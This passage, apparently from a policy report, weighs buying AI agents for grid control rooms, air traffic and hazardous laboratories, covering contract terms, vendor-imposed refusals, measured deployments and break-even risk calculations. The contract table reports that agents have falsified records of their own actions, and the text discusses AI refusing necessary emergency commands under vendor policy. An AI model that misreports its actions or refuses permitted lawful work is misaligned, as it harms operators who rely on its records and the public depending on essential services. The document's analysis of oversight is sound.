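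Developers can also interrupt supply themselves. In September 2026, after further incidents with its agents, OpenAI announced a pause in training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The reports mainly concern the company's own work, and it isn't clear that any government customer lost service. But if a supplier suspended tool use for customers, a switching agent could still answer questions but could not read measurements or run a simulation. It might keep giving fluent advice based on outdated information about the grid, so the product should shut down visibly when it loses its tools.

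### Terms to add

A contract for a control room or a hazardous laboratory needs several terms that the GSA clause lacks or only partly provides. The periods in the table are starting points for negotiation.

| Term | What the parties would agree | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen version | The tested version stays available for at least 90 days after the vendor offers a new one | The operator needs time to repeat its tests |
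| Incident notice | The vendor reports a dangerous error or unauthorised action by the same model within 24 hours, even if it happened at another customer | One fault may affect every site that uses the model |
| Independent evaluation | Evaluators whom the operator chooses can test the whole product, using cases the vendor hasn't seen | A vendor benefits from good scores on its own tests |
| Logs | The operator receives inputs, commands and tool calls as they happen, and stores them where neither the vendor nor the agent can edit them | Agents have falsified records of their own actions |
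| Tested exit | At least once a year, the operator works for a full shift without the product, and the vendor helps to export data | A supplier or a government can end supply at short notice |
| Use limits | Both sides list the permitted uses, and the vendor promises that the product won't refuse them as a matter of policy | A refusal in an emergency can be as dangerous as a bad command |

Logs need particular care because the government's rights over them have weakened. GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), treated logs as government data, but the final clause excludes them from its definition of the model's outputs. When a contract ends, vendors must delete government data and specially adapted models, including backups, unless the contracting officer tells them otherwise in writing. Deletion protects secrets, but it could destroy the model version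 an investigator needs to explain a blackout. The operator should agree in advance to preserve one copy.

### What vendors object to

Freezing a version costs money because the vendor has to keep old software running for one customer. It can also be unsafe if attackers are exploiting a flaw in the old version. The contract could let the vendor make an urgent security repair without waiting for the operator's tests, provided that the vendor tells the operator immediately and the operator can switch to its fallback until it has tested the repaired version.

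A 24-hour rule would also produce some false alarms, since vendors often won't know what went wrong by then. They may also owe confidentiality to the affected customer. A short initial warning that names the model version and the kind of failure, but not the customer, would largely solve both problems.

The software industry group BSA wants GSA to use widely available evaluation methods instead of "undisclosed, bespoke government standards". A vendor can reasonably expect to know the standard it must meet, but not to see the test cases. An operator could publish the standard, such as no more than one dangerous plan in 50,000, and keep the grid test cases secret.

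The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) asked for vendors to have time to correct a breach before the government ends a contract. This is fair if the operator can suspend the product immediately and so doesn't have to run a faulty agent while the vendor fixes it.

Buyers need bargaining power to get several of these terms. A large developer has little reason to keep an old version available for one waterworks. If GSA or a group of utilities asked for the same terms, many customers could share the cost. The drawback is that more of them would probably use the same model.

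### Who may limit lawful use?

The March draft of the GSA clause would have settled the dispute in the government's favour by barring products from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* objected that the draft left this phrase unclear, and that developers build some safety mechanisms into a model during training and can't easily remove them without changing how the model works. GSA dropped the language on safety guardrails in June (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*).

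The government argues that elected officials and courts decide what the state may do, and that a company selling software shouldn't have a veto. This argument is strongest in an emergency. If a grid operator has to disconnect 1,500 MW of demand to save the rest of the network, it can't stop to debate a vendor's policy against harming customers.

Vendors can reply that a product may be unfit for a lawful use, and that they often know its weaknesses best. There may be no law against an agency letting a language model operate a reactor's cooling pumps, but a vendor that has seen the model fail at similar tasks has good reason to forbid it. In their brief supporting Anthropic's request, 17 former national security officials argue that developers will avoid setting safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range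 of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, also warns that the ruling increases uncertainty for contractors.

These arguments concern two kinds of limit. Some limits reflect what a product can do reliably, and an operator should want the vendor to state them plainly because they belong in the safety case. Others reflect what the vendor is willing to take part in, as Anthropic's two objections did at least in part. A vendor can decline a contract on such grounds, and a government can buy elsewhere, but both should discover the disagreement before the product is running a control room.

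For infrastructure, the parties can usually avoid the second kind of dispute, since few vendors object in principle to keeping essential services running. Before deployment, the operator should test whether the AI refuses commands that sound harmful but may be necessary, such as cutting off service to a district or releasing water from a dam. If either side later wants to change the list of permitted uses, the old list should stay in force until they agree or the operator has moved to its fallback.

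## Is it safer to refuse the purchase?

An agency that can't get the evidence or contract terms it wants can decline to buy. It then keeps relying on its existing staff, software and equipment, which also fail.

### The case for buying

On Friday 13 November 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departures from US airports for more than four hours, after old switches and routers in its communications network became overloaded. Airlines had scheduled about 11,000 flights, with more than 1.5 million passengers, for the rest of that day. Contract workers caused the previous nationwide stop, in January 2023, by deleting critical files by mistake, according to *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (Rose, Kim and Chappell, 2026). By 2024 the FAA had judged that 51 of its 138 air traffic control systems were unsustainable and that 54 more might be. *US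 flight shutdown exposes deepening air traffic network crisis* (2026) reports that staff find some spare parts on auction websites.

Electricity grids are also getting harder to run. Headlines in Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability* report that NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, expects new data centres to raise peak demand by 24%. NERC has also ordered action on data centres that suddenly stop drawing power. If control rooms have more to watch but no more staff, operators will probably make more mistakes or keep larger, costlier safety margins. Better forecasts could reduce both.

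Attackers will use AI whatever a government decides, which is why the Genesis Mission's teams use it to test their own defences, as FedScoop reports. That is a good reason to buy AI that looks for intruders, but a much weaker reason to buy AI that operates circuit breakers, because an attacker could try to subvert it.

Refusing to buy AI may also weaken the state's ability to govern. Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that the US government is falling behind companies in its use of AI. A government with little experience of advanced AI may be unable to supervise the companies that build it, or to tell a good product from a bad one. The agencies she most wants to adopt AI include the Department of Energy, for its national laboratories, and others that manage key infrastructure. Her figures are from before April 2025. Agencies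 have since reported many more uses of AI, but that doesn't prove that their staff understand what they have bought.

Vaintrob also gives cautious buyers a reason to doubt that refusing is safer. Pressure to automate will probably keep growing, and an agency that holds out for years may give way suddenly after a crisis. It would then buy in a hurry, with inexperienced staff and perhaps fewer suppliers to choose from. An agency that started earlier could have learned on small systems.

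In research, the main drawback of refusing is that discoveries come later. Darío Gil, the Genesis Mission's director, expects AI to speed up research a hundredfold, according to Broadband Breakfast, and argues that the United States must move quickly to compete with China. In El País' *Darío Gil, el español al frente del mayor programa científico de Trump* (2026), he predicts transformative moments in science within five to ten years. The mission aims to double the productivity of $1 trillion of yearly research within a decade, which means about 7% growth a year. If it succeeded, delaying all of that growth by one year would lose about $70 billion worth of research in the first year alone. But the mission has not yet reported a measured gain in research output, so this estimate holds only if Gil is right.

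Gil also believes that successes in fields such as fusion will win over people who worry about the risks. They might, but they would show that the AI is useful without showing that serious accidents are rare.

### What public deployments have measured

The best measurements come from aviation, where NASA spent four years testing a machine-learning tool that suggests new routes for flights when bad weather blocks the planned ones. NASA's *Digital Flight Rerouting Capability* reports that in live use around Dallas and Houston, each rerouted flight reduced the total delay across all flights in the area by nearly an hour. NASA projects that the tool would save about 1,800 hours a year in the ten largest US terminal areas. NASA was assessing its own tool, but it used several years of real traffic.

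Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) uses an AI solar forecast, Quartz Solar, when deciding how much reserve power to hold. NESO's *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain* confirms that the forecast is fully integrated into control-room operations. Open Climate Fix, the supplier, says in *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting* that the forecast has halved large errors and helps avoid an estimated £30 million in costs each year. Halving large errors matters more for safety than reducing the average error. But if NESO holds less reserve because it trusts the forecast, it will have less spare power when the forecast is badly wrong.

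The FAA's new system, SMART, has a much shorter record. A team near Washington uses it to combine about 200 streams of data, including weather and flight paths, and sends recommendations to the FAA's command center, which passes them to controllers. Its first test, around Washington, involved 180 rerouted flights. According to FAA figures in NewsChannel 5's *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*, the average saving per flight was 10 minutes and 80 gallons of fuel. The system costs $875 million, so if each reroute is worth $1,000, the FAA needs 875,000 reroutes to recover the cost.

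### The case for waiting

These savings come steadily, while a large failure might come once in a century or never, so average performance is a poor measure of the risk. On the day of the November ground stop, airlines delayed more than 8,000 flights and cancelled 7,000. If the average delay was only an hour, the delays alone exceeded four years of NASA's projected savings. A tool that saved 1,800 hours a year but caused one such day every four years would do more harm than good, even though its record would look excellent in three of those years.

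A delay is also easier to reverse than a purchase. Five years after buying, an agency may have retired its old software and lost the staff who knew how to work without the AI. An agency that waits a year loses a year's savings but can still buy. Vaintrob's warning about a later rush weakens this argument, though an agency can use the delay to hire specialists, clean up its data and run the system in shadow operation.

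The November failure also shows the risk of replacing old equipment. The Times of Israel's *Over 2,000 flights canceled Saturday across US* (2026) reports that officials blamed new technology for overloading the antiquated network. Sources told CBS News, in *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026), that a network update had caused a reboot and a crash. Two months earlier, GAO had warned that the FAA's modernisation programme had no integrated master schedule, only 11,389 uncoordinated project schedules. Agencies therefore have strong reasons to replace old systems but also strong reasons not to rush.

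The FAA and SMART's developer say SMART did not cause the ground stop. But the FAA introduced it quickly, unveiling it in September and extending it to all 22 regional control centres on 10 November. Four weeks before that extension, House Democrats asked GAO for an audit, complaining that front-line safety staff had little or no say in SMART's development and only limited training. Even if all 180 test flights went perfectly, they would show only that serious errors probably affect fewer than one reroute in 60.

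People who want AI to spread quickly also have a reason to be careful. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl held back nuclear energy for decades. One disaster in a control room could do the same to useful AI. But CNAS doesn't recommend waiting for complete evidence, because safeguards take time to develop and the danger may arrive before they are ready.

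### A break-even calculation

Suppose AI would save a country $200 million a year in routine outages but add 0.001 to the yearly chance of a large failure. If that failure costs L dollars, the expected net benefit each year is

$200 million − 0.001 × L

The purchase breaks even when L is $200 billion. For comparison, *Why power outages do more economic damage than we think* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites an early estimate of $24 billion for the total losses from the US winter storm of January 2026. Such estimates are probably too low. RMI, a clean energy non-profit, calculates that US disaster figures leave out at least $35 billion a year in business losses.

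| Added yearly chance of a large failure | Break-even cost of the failure | Net yearly benefit if it costs $24 billion | Net yearly benefit if it costs $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | $20 trillion | About $200 million | $198 million |
| 0.0001 | $2 trillion | $198 million | $180 million |
| 0.001 | $200 billion | $176 million | Zero |
| 0.01 | $20 billion | A loss of $40 million | A loss of $1.8 billion |

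If a failure would be as costly as the storm, buying the system is worthwhile as long as it adds less than about a one in 120 chance of such a failure each year. Nobody has measured that added chance, and it can't be measured soon by watching one grid. Ten years without a large failure would show only that the yearly chance is probably below 26%, and it would take about 360 years without one to show that the chance is below one in 120. Agencies have to estimate it from indirect evidence, such as simulations and the failure rates of individual parts.

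Buying the AI might raise or lower the overall chance of a major blackout. If the grid already has a 2% yearly chance of one and AI would prevent a tenth of those blackouts, it removes 0.002 from that chance, twice what it adds. Buying would then be better however much harm a blackout did. An optimist and a pessimist can therefore agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about which row applies, or whether any does.

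Limits on the system's authority change both the savings and the risk. Suppose they cut the added chance to 0.0001 but reduce the savings to $120 million, because people have to check more of the work. The limited system then breaks even at $1.2 trillion instead of $200 billion, so it is much easier to justify than the unlimited one if the only alternative is to buy nothing.

But the agency should also compare the two versions. The unlimited version saves $80 million more each year than the limited one, but its chance of a large failure is 0.0009 higher, so it is better only if that failure would cost less than about $89 billion. If the failure would cost $24 billion, the unlimited version is better. Someone who still prefers the limits could argue that a failure would cost more than that, that the estimated chance is unreliable, or that large losses deserve extra weight.

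The calculation is least useful for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. If an escape could cost $10 trillion, a benefit of $200 million a year justifies adding at most a one in 50,000 chance of an escape each year. No test could show that the added risk for the whole laboratory is that low, so the decision has to depend on what the software can physically reach.

### Between buying and refusing

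An agency can compromise by buying AI that only advises. NASA's tool, Quartz Solar and SMART all leave the decision to people, so the agency can get benefits like theirs without letting AI act alone. In Houston, airlines approved 62% of the reroutes NASA's tool proposed, which suggests they were not accepting whatever it offered. An agency should worry more if its staff accept nearly everything the AI suggests. Advice can still cause harm, and the agency gives up benefits that depend on speed, such as faster load shedding.

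Starting with low-hazard fields would suit research particularly well. If one research project in 20 is hazardous, delaying only those projects for a year would cost about $3.5 billion of the $70 billion in the earlier example. Gil calls the mission a "decade-long endeavor" in FedScoop, so there is time to begin with batteries and polymers, although the mission's challenges already include weapon components and automated biology. Low-hazard work can teach staff how to test agents and negotiate contracts, but an agent's clean record with polymers is poor evidence that it is safe to use with pathogens.

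Vaintrob would probably accept much of this, since she wants agencies to separate low-risk from high-risk uses, agree on red lines and keep backup systems with qualified staff. She also warns that agencies will drop safeguards that are too burdensome, especially in a crisis. A few strict limits on dangerous uses may therefore protect the public better than a long checklist for every use.

The other option is to delay the purchase until a particular piece of evidence exists. Mike O'Donnell, a former senior FAA official, advises against putting too much trust in AI until it has proven itself "time and time again". That is sensible, but the FAA couldn't tell from it when to stop waiting. A better condition would specify what evidence is needed, who must produce it and by when.

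For example, the FAA could have kept SMART in the Washington area for six months while it trained staff at every centre and recorded how often they rejected a recommendation and whether they were right to. If SMART saves about as much as NASA projects for its own tool, the wait would have meant about 900 more hours of delay. The evidence an agency requires must also be obtainable. An agency that insists on direct proof of a failure rate of one in 1,000 years has in effect refused the purchase.

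### Facts and acceptable risk

Better evidence could narrow several of these disagreements. Auditors could check whether Quartz Solar really saves £30 million a year. Researchers could compare agencies that adopted AI early with those that waited, to see whether the late adopters rushed and the early ones became better at supervising suppliers. Simulations and records of near misses could at least narrow the range of plausible estimates for how much AI adds to the chance of a large failure.

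Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same numbers. Split among 10 million households, the break-even example gives each one $20 a year in return for a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of losing $20,000. The expected loss is also $20, but many people would refuse, for the same reason that they pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim. No experiment can show how much extra weight a government should give large losses. Counting them at three times their dollar value would lower the break-even cost from $200 billion to about $67 billion.

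An average also doesn't show who bears the loss. A long blackout is far more dangerous for someone who depends on a ventilator at home than for someone with a generator, though both save the same $20. Residents can't opt out of their grid, so some people conclude that a government shouldn't add even a small risk of disaster just to lower their bills. Supporters of buying can reply that passengers never agreed to depend on 51 unsustainable air traffic systems, and that a government also chooses a risk for them by leaving those systems in place.
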